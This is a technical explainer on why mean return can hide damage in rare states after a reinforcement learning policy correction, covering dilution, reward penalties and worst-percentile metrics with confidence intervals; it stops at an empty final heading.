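# Tail-risk metrics for reinforcement learning agents after a policy correction

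## Policy corrections, episodes and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to receive more. After training, developers often discover a mistake and change the agent to remove it. This change is called a correction. A correction can remove the mistake but make the agent worse in rare situations. Because these situations are rare, the agent's average score may stay level or even rise. Tail-risk metrics measure the worst outcomes instead of the average one. Examples are the average score over the worst 5% of test runs and the share of runs that end in a crash. Some of these metrics come from finance, where they are used to measure large losses.

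### An agent and its score

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses a small standard problem as a test case, and it illustrates policy corrections, episodes and returns. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to take it straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gather speed.

The *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, given by the car's position (between −1.2 and 0.6) and velocity (between −0.07 and 0.07). The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An action is a push between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), and the policy is a neural network that turns the position and velocity into a push. An *episode* is one run from a start state to an end, and the car's episode ends when it reaches position 0.45. The *start distribution* is the rule for drawing start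 states, and it puts the car at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4.

The *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step. The car should arrive in as few steps as possible, so a simple choice is −1 per step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode: an 84-step episode has a return of −84. (Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The plain sum is enough for what follows.) The *mean return* of a policy π is the average over its episodes,

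$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_T\,],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and T is the last step. The policy that Zhou and colleagues trained took 83.8 steps on average over 1,000 runs, so on this scoring its mean return is about −83.8.

A *rare state* is one that few episodes reach under the normal start distribution. Rarity also depends on the policy. If a correction makes the car swing further left, positions near the left edge stop being rare.

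### Kinds of correction

The most common correction is fine-tuning on failure cases, which means training the agent further on data from situations where it did badly. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a current version for driving. After each training round, the developers test the policy on constructed traffic scenarios and use the failures they find to decide what training data to generate next.

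A local patch keeps the old policy and overrides it only in states with chosen features. In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) let users of a Super Mario clone pick the relevant features of a bad moment, such as the distance to the enemy or the presence of a cliff, along with a better action and a goal. The program then trained a small replacement policy in about 5 to 30 seconds and applied it in every state that matched those features. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents a stricter design, in which a digital circuit adds a stored correction to the controller's output inside the repaired cells of the state space and zero elsewhere.

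Some agents run alongside a safety controller, a more cautious program that predicts whether a proposed action leads to an unsafe state and substitutes another action if it does. The correction is then to train the policy on these substitutions until it no longer needs them. Zhou and colleagues required their car to arrive at the hilltop no faster than 0.02, a limit that the original policy broke. A policy trained only to imitate the substitutions took 89.3 steps on average. A second method, which also kept the new policy's actions as close as possible to the old one's, met the limit in 84.9 steps.

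The newest kind of correction is the direct edit, which calculates new values for some of the network's weights without training. Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, worked on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot dropped the cube too early when told to put the cube then the banana in the bowl, but it usually succeeded when the instruction mentioned the bowl twice. They computed a weight change that makes the network process the original instruction as it processes the longer one, and successes on new test episodes rose from 27 to 106 out of 128. Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, had a language-model agent rewrite the connections of two nearly inactive neurons, about 6,000 of the model's 3.35 billion parameters,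 so that the robot makes a corrective movement when it gets stuck.

### Why a correction spreads to other states

A neural network policy uses the same weights to compute the action in every state, so a weight change that corrects the action in one state also shifts it in others, by amounts the developer didn't choose. If the policy were a table with one row per state, the developer could change one row without affecting the rest.

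Zhou and colleagues encountered this with a simulated car in a roundabout. They added an icy patch to the road and trained the policy on a safety controller's rescues of the car. After they removed the ice, the policy trained by plain imitation still steered inward where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary. The researchers suspected overfitting. The car's state included only position, velocity and heading, so the network could not distinguish an icy road from a dry one on the approach. The policy from their second method stayed in its lane without the ice.

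Local patches leave the shared weights unchanged, but they can still affect behavior outside the patched region. A patched agent leaves that region at a different position or speed than before, and may then enter states that the old policy rarely visited, where the old rule still applies but is untested. A patch keyed to features also applies in every state with those features, including states its author didn't consider.

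How far can a single training step reach? The classic measurement is from Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. They studied agents of the DQN type playing Atari games. Such an agent estimates the future return of each possible action and takes the action with the highest estimate, the "greedy" one. They defined the change between an old policy π and a new one π′ as

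$$\overline{W}(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\Big[\tfrac12\sum_a |\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)|\Big],$$

where s is a state drawn from a distribution d and a runs over the actions. For greedy policies the bracket is 1 if the preferred action switched and 0 if it didn't, so $\overline{W}$ is just the share of states with a switch. In a typical DQN run that share was about 10% after one gradient update, that is, one small adjustment of the weights. Two quite different agents gave similar averages, about 9% for DoubleDQN (which learned from 32 recorded steps per update) and 6% for R2D2. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, the median guess was 1,000.

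The proposed explanation for the switching is that updates are noisy and each one can affect all states through the network. Replacing the deep network with a linear function sharply reduced the switching, but holding the training data fixed did not. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn more narrowly, as the unexpected change in a network's outputs for states outside the batch it just learned from. This definition fits corrections better.

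The 10% figure shows that updates affect states well beyond the ones they target, but it doesn't measure how much damage a given correction did. Many switches do no harm, because several actions often lead to the same result. In the game Pong, the greedy action kept changing in about 5% of states per update long after the score had stopped moving. Schaul and colleagues also drew their states from the agent's recent experience, so states that the agent rarely visits barely affect the average. Their preliminary test on a digit classifier also showed no large churn in ordinary supervised learning, and imitating a safety controller is essentially supervised learning.

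### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Churn happens from one update to the next, whereas forgetting is the lasting loss of a skill after a whole course of fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes the form of forgetting most relevant to rare states. It divides a task into CLOSE states, which the agent meets early in fine-tuning, and FAR states, which it reaches only later. While the agent practises on CLOSE states, its behaviour on FAR states deteriorates, often catastrophically, even though it started out competent there. Rare states are in much the same position as FAR states, because the correction data contain few or none of them.

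*RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) shows how badly a policy correction can go. The experiment started with a robot policy that succeeded in 59.8% of episodes across ten simulated tasks. Karli and Fitzgerald collected demonstrations of recovery from uncertain moments in five of the tasks, fine-tuned the policy on them in several ways, and tested each resulting policy on 500 episodes.

| Fine-tuning data and method | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new data | Other five tasks |
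|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery data only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| Recovery data only, much smaller steps | 62.8% | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| Recovery data only, penalty on moving important weights | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |
| Recovery data mixed with the old training data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Training on the recovery data alone ruined performance even on the tasks that the data came from. Mixing in the old data gave the best results on every measure, but it protects only behaviour that the old data cover. Cautious updates preserved most of the old skill but lost much of the improvement.

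Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than training on demonstrations. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on language models and a robot arm. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement kept more of their old abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new policies on the new task's inputs. A curve fitted to it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image problem and 71% in language models. They could not explain why KL divergence predicts forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) qualifies the result, reporting that output divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting and that reinforcement learning also left more of the internal circuits intact in a 3-billion-parameter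 language model.

The evidence for robots is mixed. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when vision-language-action models learn tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning, but it credits the large pretrained model and LoRA (which trains a small add-on to frozen weights) as well as reinforcement learning, which was not enough on its own. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model did best after two rounds of online reinforcement learning. Further rounds cut its success rate from 55.09% to 45.12%, which the paper attributes to forgetting.

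Forgetting is therefore avoidable on average, but that doesn't show that the rare states are safe. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the divergence over the new task's inputs and measured forgetting by scores on whole benchmarks. A switch from braking to accelerating in one state out of ten thousand would hardly change either number. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) comes closer to the problem, with a benchmark for the knowledge that driving models lose in fine-tuning, especially in long-tail and safety-critical scenes.

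Small weight edits have side effects too. On a hammering task, Coelho and Solowjow's edit raised success from 56.5% to 70.5% of 200 scenes, fixing 41 scenes and breaking 13. On a task of putting objects into a basket, another edit fixed 121 scenes and broke 37. It is hard to know how many of the new failures the edits caused, because a robot can fail a scene on one attempt and pass it on the next with nothing changed.

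### Three sources of variation

The first reason scores vary is that episodes differ. The car's starting position is drawn from the start distribution for each episode, and the environment may add noise, such as a gust of wind or an unlucky bounce.

The agent's actions may also be random. Many policies output probabilities and draw an action from them, so the same state can lead to different actions. Developers can sometimes remove this randomness. Zhou and colleagues, for example, added a final layer to their network that outputs the average action instead of a random draw.

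These two sources are hard to separate in practice. Abbas and Seraj ran an unedited policy twice on the same 16 scenes with the same random seeds (the numbers that initialise a computer's random draws), and it succeeded 14 times in the first run and 8 times in the second. Two runs of one edited policy gave the same result on only 46 of 64 scenes.

The correction procedure is the remaining source of randomness. Fine-tuning draws its training examples in random order, and reinforcement learning explores at random, so repeating the procedure with another seed yields a different corrected policy. A *correction run* is one execution of the procedure with one seed.

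Which sources matter depends on the question. "Is this policy safe?" concerns one fixed set of weights, usually the set about to go into use. Variation between episodes and the agent's own randomness are what count, and the remedy is more episodes. "Is this procedure safe?" concerns the policies that the correction would produce if someone ran it again, on next month's model for example. That needs several correction runs. Suppose a tester makes m correction runs and tests each resulting policy on n independent episodes. The variance of the overall average is then

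$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{m\,n},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance of the policies' true mean returns from run to run, and $\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}$ is the variance of returns within one policy, averaged over the policies. More episodes shrink only the second term. A million episodes with a single corrected policy leave the first term exactly where it was.

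Published corrections often rest on one or two runs. *LaWanle* (2026) reports the same fine-tune of a driving policy from two starting points, with the pass rate on one benchmark rising by 0.131 in one case and 0.040 in the other. The uncertainty intervals overlap (0.040 to 0.227 and −0.048 to 0.130), so the gap may be chance, but a reader who saw only one run would get quite a different impression of the method depending on which one it was. The seeds are those of the parent policies, so the comparison also includes differences from the original training.

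Direct edits also depend on which failures were recorded. Abbas and Seraj's formula has no random step, and the same recorded failures give the same weights bit for bit, but a new set gives a different edit. With failures they selected by hand, a compact version of their edit raised success from 19 to 102 of 128 episodes. When their software repeated the procedure on newly recorded failures, success on another set of test episodes rose from 8 to 36 of 64.

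## Why mean return can hide damage in rare states

Developers usually judge an agent by its mean return, which weights each kind of episode by how often it occurs. A correction can therefore look like an improvement because of a small gain in ordinary episodes, even if it does serious damage in rare ones.

### The dilution formula

Suppose that a fraction p of episodes reach some rare state. Write $m_{\text{rare}}$ for the mean return of those episodes and $m_{\text{ord}}$ for the mean return of all the others. The overall mean is the weighted average

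$$J = (1-p)\,m_{\text{ord}} + p\,m_{\text{rare}}.$$

If a correction lowers $m_{\text{rare}}$ by D and changes nothing else, J falls by pD. A loss of 50 points in one episode out of a thousand lowers the mean by 0.05. If the correction also raises the return of ordinary episodes by G, the total change is

$$\Delta J = (1-p)\,G - p\,D,$$

and the mean rises whenever G is larger than pD/(1−p).

The formula holds when the agent reaches the rare state as often as before. If the correction changes this frequency from p to p′, ΔJ gains the term (p′ − p)(m′<sub>rare</sub> − m′<sub>ord</sub>), where primes mark values after the correction. If the agent does worse in the rare state than in ordinary states, visiting it more often lowers the mean, but again only slightly if the visits remain rare.

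### A running example

The following invented numbers describe one agent before and after a correction. Returns from episodes without a failure, including those that reach the rare state, follow a bell curve.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return of episodes without a failure | 100 | 101 |
| Standard deviation of those returns | 5 | 5 |
| Share of episodes that reach the rare state | 1% | 1% |
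| Share of those that fail | 5% | 50% |
| Return of a failed episode | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate over all episodes | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Mean return over all episodes | 99.95 | 100.50 |

The agent now fails ten times as often, but its mean return has gone up. In episodes that reach the rare state, the mean return dropped from 95 to 50.5, so D is 44.5, which lowers the overall mean by 0.445 points. The one-point gain in the other 99% of episodes raises it by 0.99, so the net change is about +0.55.

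The corrected agent could do much worse in the rare state and still have a higher mean return than the old policy. If it failed every time it reached that state, its mean return would be 0.99 × 101 = 99.99, still slightly above the old policy's 99.95.

A failed episode is easy to spot among individual returns because it returns 0 while almost all others return between 85 and 115, but averaging hides it. A short test may also contain no failures. The corrected policy has about a 61% chance of never failing in 100 test episodes, and telling the two policies apart by their failures takes thousands of episodes.

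The problem grows when an agent handles far more inputs in use than in testing. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) describe a prompt that makes a chat model misbehave and occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test set of a million prompts would probably not include it, but it would appear about a hundred times in ten billion prompts in use. They add that if an agent's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, forecasting from the common inputs cannot make up for the missing tests.

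### High returns without a safety proof

CartPole is a standard test problem in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Each step earns one point until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart leaves its track, or 500 steps have passed. The return is thus the number of steps before the first violation. CartPole should be a favorable case for using mean return to judge safety, because every violation lowers the return.

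König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, checked this with decision-tree policies. A decision tree picks an action through a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the pole's angle is above a certain value. The questions divide the space of states into boxes, with one action for each box. That makes it possible to check all start states at once, by a method called reachability analysis:

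1. Start with the box of all allowed start states, $S_0$.
2. Cut it along the tree's boundaries, so that each piece has a single action.
3. Move each piece forward one step under its action and draw a new box around the result.
4. Check whether any box extends past the safety limits. If none does, repeat from the second step.

In exact form, each round computes $S_{i+1} = \{f(s,\pi(s)) : s\in S_i\}$, where f gives the next state. If no box crosses a limit in 200 rounds, the program has proved the policy safe for 200 steps from every start state. Otherwise it reports the number of *verified safe steps*, which are the steps before any box crossed a limit.

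König and colleagues trained 53 policies with two different methods and picked three from each method that averaged at least 490 points over 30 episodes. The verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and it could verify one of them for only 27 steps. Ranking the policies by return also gave a different order than ranking them by verified steps.

For two of the six, the researchers found actual episodes that broke the limits before step 200. One of these policies did so from only 12 of 100 million sampled start states. A test of 1,000 episodes has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. By the dilution formula, even if every episode from those 12 starts lost all 500 points, the mean would fall by only 0.00006.

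The other four policies may well be safe, because the verifier returns "safe" when it finds a proof and "unsafe" whenever it doesn't. In the third step above, the states that a piece moves to rarely form an exact box, so the new box includes some states that the policy can never reach. The median excess per step is at most 0.02% of the box's width. But if a box extends even slightly past one of the tree's boundaries, the verifier cuts it there and also follows the sliver under a different action. Over many steps these slivers multiply, and one of them may cross a safety limit that no real episode would cross.

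König and colleagues measured how much this matters by splitting the problematic start regions into 16 smaller boxes, which fit more tightly. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the original had failed. So the count of verified safe steps is a lower bound that depends partly on the verifier. The count can also stop early because the computer runs out of memory.

These six policies show how much a mean near the maximum can leave out, but none had been through a correction, so they don't show how often corrections cause this kind of damage. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) gives some further evidence that a high return can hide unsafe behavior. It groups CartPole results by return, and even near the maximum of 500, the share of unsafe episodes differed between training methods.

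### A correction that lowered the mean

The same project corrected policies, and in that work mean return moved in the opposite direction. When the verifier found a box that crossed a limit, König and colleagues traced it back ten steps, to a region from which the agent might still recover. They fine-tuned the policy by starting half of the training episodes in such regions and half from the normal start distribution. The first unsafe state in an episode reduced the reward by an extra 100 points. After each round, the verifier checked the new policy, and the researchers kept it only if it had at least as many verified safe steps as the old one.

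They ran this 48 times, with up to 11 rounds per run. A control group went through the same procedure but started all its training episodes normally.

| | Before | Half the starts in traced-back regions | Normal starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean verified safe steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Mean return | 496 ± 9 | 423 ± 108 | 477 ± 58 |

The "at least" is there because 40 of the 48 main runs ended when the verifier ran out of memory. No run reached a proof for all 200 steps.

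Someone looking only at mean return would conclude that the correction had failed, although the policies had become provably safe for about 29 more steps on average. Most of the drop came from the worse half of the runs. The median return was still 492, so the better half had barely lost anything, and the worse half must have averaged around 350.

That loss is also real damage, because a return of 350 in CartPole means that the pole fell or the cart left the track after 350 steps. According to König and colleagues, the likely reason is that training episodes ended at step 200, so the agent got no more practice at later steps, although the return counts up to 500. The control group had the same cut-off but lost less, which suggests that the difficult starts also contributed. Episodes from those starts were also shorter, since they began partway through the 200 steps. The verifier missed the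 later loss because it covered only the early steps, though it checked every start state. The mean return covered all 500 steps but only typical starts, so it missed early failures from rare ones.

Correction can also improve safety and mean return together. König and colleagues corrected policies for the car in the valley, where "safe" meant reaching the hilltop within 200 steps from every start position. At first they could prove this for an average of 55.7% of the start regions. After at most five rounds they had a full proof in 53 of 60 runs, against 46 of 60 for the control group, and the mean return rose from 84 to 92. The verdicts were also more accurate here. Of the start regions that the verifier couldn't clear in a separate check, 98.6% contained a real episode that missed the goal.

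### When the score leaves safety out

In CartPole a violation at least reduces the reward, but many scores for robots don't include safety. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-arm policies on household tasks and scored success and safety separately. A program checked at every step whether the robot had spilled something, collided or done things in a forbidden order. Between 6% and 21% of the successful episodes broke a safety rule. Two policies with almost the same success rate had violation rates six percentage points apart.

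Dilution affected the safety scores too. Before fine-tuning, the policies scored 78% to 83% on safety, largely because they often never touched anything. They broke a rule in 30% to 54% of the episodes in which they engaged with an object. One model, π0.5, engaged in 41% of its episodes and broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% of all episodes. Fine-tuning on safe demonstrations raised its engagement to 84% and cut violations in those episodes to 21%, or about 18% of all episodes. The overall violation rate hardly changed, even though the robot had become much safer when it engaged with objects.

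### Pricing failure in the reward

The developer can make the damage show up in the mean by penalizing failure heavily enough. In the running example, suppose a failed episode returns −10,000 instead of 0. The mean is then 0.9995 × 100 − 0.0005 × 10,000, or about 95, before the correction and 50.5 after it, so nobody needs a separate metric to see the damage. Any failure return below about −121 makes the true mean fall.

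Judging policies by mean return alone has a serious theoretical defense. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which a reward can express everything a designer wants. It starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four classic axioms about rational preferences and adds a fifth about how preferences treat time. If a designer's preferences satisfy all five, some reward exists whose mean return, with suitable discounting, ranks policies exactly as the designer would. Tail metrics would add nothing to a mean computed with that reward.

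Two of the axioms are open to dispute for catastrophes. *Continuity* requires that, given a good, a middling and a terrible outcome, some gamble between the good and the terrible one is exactly as attractive as the middling one. In effect, no catastrophe can be treated as infinitely bad. A designer who would accept no chance of a catastrophe, however small, violates the axiom.

*Independence* requires that mixing the same third outcome into two options never changes which one is better. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives. For example, suppose a designer compares policies by their worst 5% of episodes and prefers A to B. If both policies are then given a 95% chance of the same disaster, worse than any of their other outcomes, their worst 5% become identical and the preference disappears, which violates independence.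 Decision theorists have long argued over whether the designer or the axiom is at fault.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, so a designer who accepts all the axioms still has to find it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published rewards for driving agents, nine of which they could analyse in enough detail. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed the higher return.

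For the other two, they calculated how often a car could crash before its mean return fell below that of a parked car. If G is the return of a trip, the break-even point is the success probability q at which

$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest one, an agent with 2,000 times that teenager's estimated crash rate would get a higher mean return by driving than by parking. This is a small sample of older research, and several of the papers judged their agents by measures other than return. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that the problem persisted, since developers still set collision penalties by hand and no safety standard defines safety in a form they could use in a reward.

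By the same calculation, a return of −10,000 for a failure is a milder penalty than it seems. Suppose that not running the agent returns 0. With ordinary episodes returning 101, running the agent is worthwhile as long as it fails in less than 1% of episodes. The corrected policy fails in 0.5%, so by mean return it is still better than no agent. That may be reasonable if a failure is a dropped cup, but the penalty is far too small if a failure is a car crash. To limit the tolerated failure rate to one in a million episodes, a failure would need a return of about −100 million.

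Large penalties also make training harder. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a collision reward of −1000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed at impact. At the top speed of 6 metres per second, that is −36,500, whereas the reward for a step spent standing still is −4. The predicted returns changed so sharply near collisions that the researchers had to split the prediction into two parts, one for collisions and one for everything else. Knox and colleagues also warn that an agent with a heavy penalty may learn early on that it drives badly and stop moving. They suggest raising the penalty gradually as the agent improves.

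In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) penalized agents for causing catastrophes in Atari games. In Space Invaders, their algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so they couldn't make the penalty for a catastrophe larger than the reward an agent could earn elsewhere. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty higher than the best possible return, but the agents never stopped causing catastrophes. The Pong agent had apparently learned to avoid the forbidden zone so well that it no longer received the penalty, and then forgot to avoid the zone. After it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

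A tester can avoid these training problems by leaving the training reward alone and applying the larger failure penalty only when scoring test episodes, but the mean is still hard to estimate. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 episodes with each policy in the running example and scores each failure at −10,000. Each failure then lowers the measured mean by about 10 points. The old policy has a 61% chance of not failing at all, which gives a measured mean of about 100. One failure gives about 90, so the measured mean is almost never near the true value of 95. The corrected policy will typically fail between two and nine times, which gives a measured mean between about 81 and 10. The penalized mean is essentially a count of failures in different units, with the same uncertainty as the count.

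Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, put this in general terms with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. If returns can differ by at most a, then

$$n \ge \frac{a^2\,\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that the measured mean doesn't exceed the true one by more than ε. A price that makes the range of returns 100 times wider therefore raises the requirement 10,000-fold for the same ε. This is a worst-case bound, and the comparison is a bit unfair, because a higher price also makes the damage larger and a larger drop needs less precision to detect. But the bound does show why a test that was long enough for ordinary returns can be hopelessly short once failures dominate the mean.

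Uesato and colleagues trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and the median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than the agent's entire training, for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. An adversarial search for bad starting poses was much quicker. Uesato and colleagues also used random testing to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. By the end of the test, 36 had never fallen, so no penalty for falling, however large, could have separated them.

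## Worst-percentile episodes

A tester can sort the test episodes by return and examine the worst ones instead of assigning a numerical penalty to failures. The worst-percentile return is the return that a chosen fraction α of episodes fall at or below. If the 5th percentile is 92, about one episode in twenty returns 92 or less. The financial term for this number is value-at-risk.

### Reading a percentile off a test

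Let R be the return of a random episode. The worst-percentile return at tail level α is

$$q_\alpha = \min\{x : P(R \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

To estimate it from N episodes, sort the returns from worst to best, $R_{(1)} \le R_{(2)} \le \dots \le R_{(N)}$, and take the one at rank αN, rounded up:

$$\hat q_\alpha = R_{(\lceil \alpha N \rceil)}.$$

With 1,000 episodes, the estimated 5th percentile is the 50th-worst return and the estimated 0.1th percentile is the very worst.

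The "min" in the definition matters when returns have gaps. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe an agent with no safety cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. With costs counted as negative returns, any number from −100 to 0 is a valid 10th percentile, because at least a tenth of the episodes lie at or below it and at least nine tenths lie at or above it. The formula above gives −100. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, define value-at-risk as the highest such number, which here is 0, the return of an episode with no safety cost.

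Software can make this worse by interpolating between neighbouring returns. Suppose one of 100 episodes failed with a return of 0 and the second-worst returned 88. The 1st percentile is 0 by the rule above. The rule in StatsDirect's *Quantile Confidence Interval* interpolates at rank 1.01 and gives about 0.9. The default in the programming language R interpolates at rank 1.99 and gives about 87, which hides the failure almost completely.

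Papers also count the level from different ends of the distribution. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) uses VaR with the subscript 0.9 for the cost that only the worst 10% of episodes exceed.

### A confidence interval for any distribution

Low percentiles are harder to measure than the median. According to *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, the standard error of the 10th percentile of a bell curve is more than a third larger than that of the median. By the same formula, the 1st percentile has about three times the median's standard error, so measuring it as precisely takes about nine times as many episodes.

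Returns often don't follow a bell curve. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents 100 times on each of 59 control tasks with two standard algorithms. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions of the runs' average returns passed a standard test for a bell curve.

There is an interval that works without any assumption about the shape. Each episode falls at or below $q_\alpha$ with probability α (assuming for now that returns are continuous). The number B of such episodes in a test therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The k-th worst return lies at or below $q_\alpha$ exactly when at least k episodes do, so

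$$P(R_{(k)} \le q_\alpha) = P(B \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\,\alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{N-i}.$$

OpenTURNS's *Exact quantile confidence interval based on order statistics* explains how to turn this into an interval. The method uses a lower rank for which the probability is at least 97.5% and an upper rank for which it is at most 2.5%. The returns at these two ranks enclose the true percentile with at least 95% confidence. For the 5th percentile and 1,000 episodes, they are the 37th-worst and 65th-worst returns. For the corrected policy in the running example, this interval would typically run from about 91.8 to 93.2.

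The method dates back to at least Thompson (1936), who dealt with populations whose distribution has an unknown form in *On Confidence Ranges for the Median and Other Expectation Distributions*. Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, showed that confidence intervals of this kind hold for every continuous distribution, and modified them to hold for any distribution. The modification is useful for agents because their returns often tie. A CartPole test, for example, may contain hundreds of episodes with a return of exactly 500.

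### The smallest useful test

A short test may contain no episode from the tail. All N returns lie above $q_\alpha$ with probability $(1-\alpha)^N$. For the worst observed return to lie at or below $q_\alpha$ with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which means

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

That comes to 59 episodes for the 5th percentile, 299 for the 1st and 2,995 for the 0.1th. A good approximation is 3/α.

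Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, used this calculation for a four-legged robot that had to avoid randomly placed obstacles. The robot succeeded in all 50 test runs. Since 0.9 to the power of 50 is about 0.005, they could be 99.5% confident that it succeeds at least 90% of the time. In another project, they tested two controllers on 300 runs each to get a lower bound on the 1st percentile of each controller's safety score. They then ran 20,000 more to check, and both bounds held.

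The worst return in 59 episodes is a cautious bound on the 5th percentile but a poor estimate of it. The corrected policy in the running example has a 5th percentile of 92.5, but its worst return in 59 episodes would be 0 in about a quarter of tests and around 89 in the rest. A longer test allows a tighter bound that doesn't depend on a single extreme episode. With 93 episodes, the second-worst return lies at or below the 5th percentile with 95% confidence, and with 124 episodes, the third-worst does. Murphy's *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (1948) charts this trade-off for samples of up to 500.

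### What a percentile misses

In the running example, the correction raised the failure rate from 0.05% to 0.5% of episodes. Whether a percentile reveals this increase depends on its level.

| Tail level α | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| 1% | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| 0.1% | 83.5 | 0 |

At the 5% level, the corrected policy looks better than the old one. Failed episodes fill the lowest ranks, but when their share f is smaller than α, the percentile still falls among the ordinary episodes. It equals the percentile of the ordinary episodes alone at the slightly lower level (α − f)/(1 − f). For the corrected policy this level is 4.5% instead of 5%, which lowers the percentile by about 0.2 points, less than the one-point gain in ordinary episodes. Even if the corrected agent failed every time it reached the rare state, its 5th percentile would be 92.3, above the old policy's 91.8.

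A percentile also doesn't measure how bad the episodes below it are. If each failure returned −10,000 instead of 0, the 5th and 1st percentiles would not change.

Santara and colleagues compared an expert policy with policies that had learned to imitate it, using 50 episodes each. On a task with a hopping robot, the 10th-percentile return was about 3,755 for the expert and 3,746 for the policy trained with their own method, so the two look equally safe by that measure. But the average return of the episodes below that percentile was about 2,675 for the expert and 3,728 for the imitator, which suggests that the expert's worst episodes were much worse. Only about five episodes per policy fall in this tail, though, so a couple of falls by the robot could account for the whole gap.

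### Choosing the level

A small change in the level can switch the result abruptly from almost no damage to total collapse. At a level of 0.6%, the correction in the running example lowers the percentile from 87.3 to 85.6, which looks like a minor loss. At 0.4%, it lowers the percentile from 86.5 to 0. Which outcome appears depends only on whether the level is above or below the corrected policy's failure rate of 0.5%.

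The level has to be below the frequency of the event that the tester wants to catch. That frequency is usually unknown, and a correction may have changed it. The tester should fix the level before the test, because trying several levels after seeing the results would let them pick whichever verdict they like. In the running example, the 5% level supports releasing the corrected policy and the 0.1% level supports withdrawing it.

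Developers who don't know how often a policy fails can set the percentile level to the highest failure rate they would tolerate. If they would accept at most one failure in a thousand episodes, the level is 0.1%. Any policy that fails more often than that will have a 0.1th percentile of 0.

The measured percentile is still unreliable when the failure rate is close to the percentile level. The old policy fails in 0.05% of episodes, half the 0.1% level, so its true 0.1th percentile is 83.5, which is not a failure. In a test of 3,000 episodes, the estimate is the third-worst return. The old policy has about a 19% chance of failing at least three times, which would make its estimate 0 as well. With 10,000 episodes, the chance of a 0 estimate drops to about 3%.

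No practical percentile level is low enough to catch very rare failures. König and colleagues' CartPole policy broke its limits when started from 12 of 100 million sampled states. A tester would need a level of about 0.000012% and around 25 million episodes to catch those failures.

### The single worst episode

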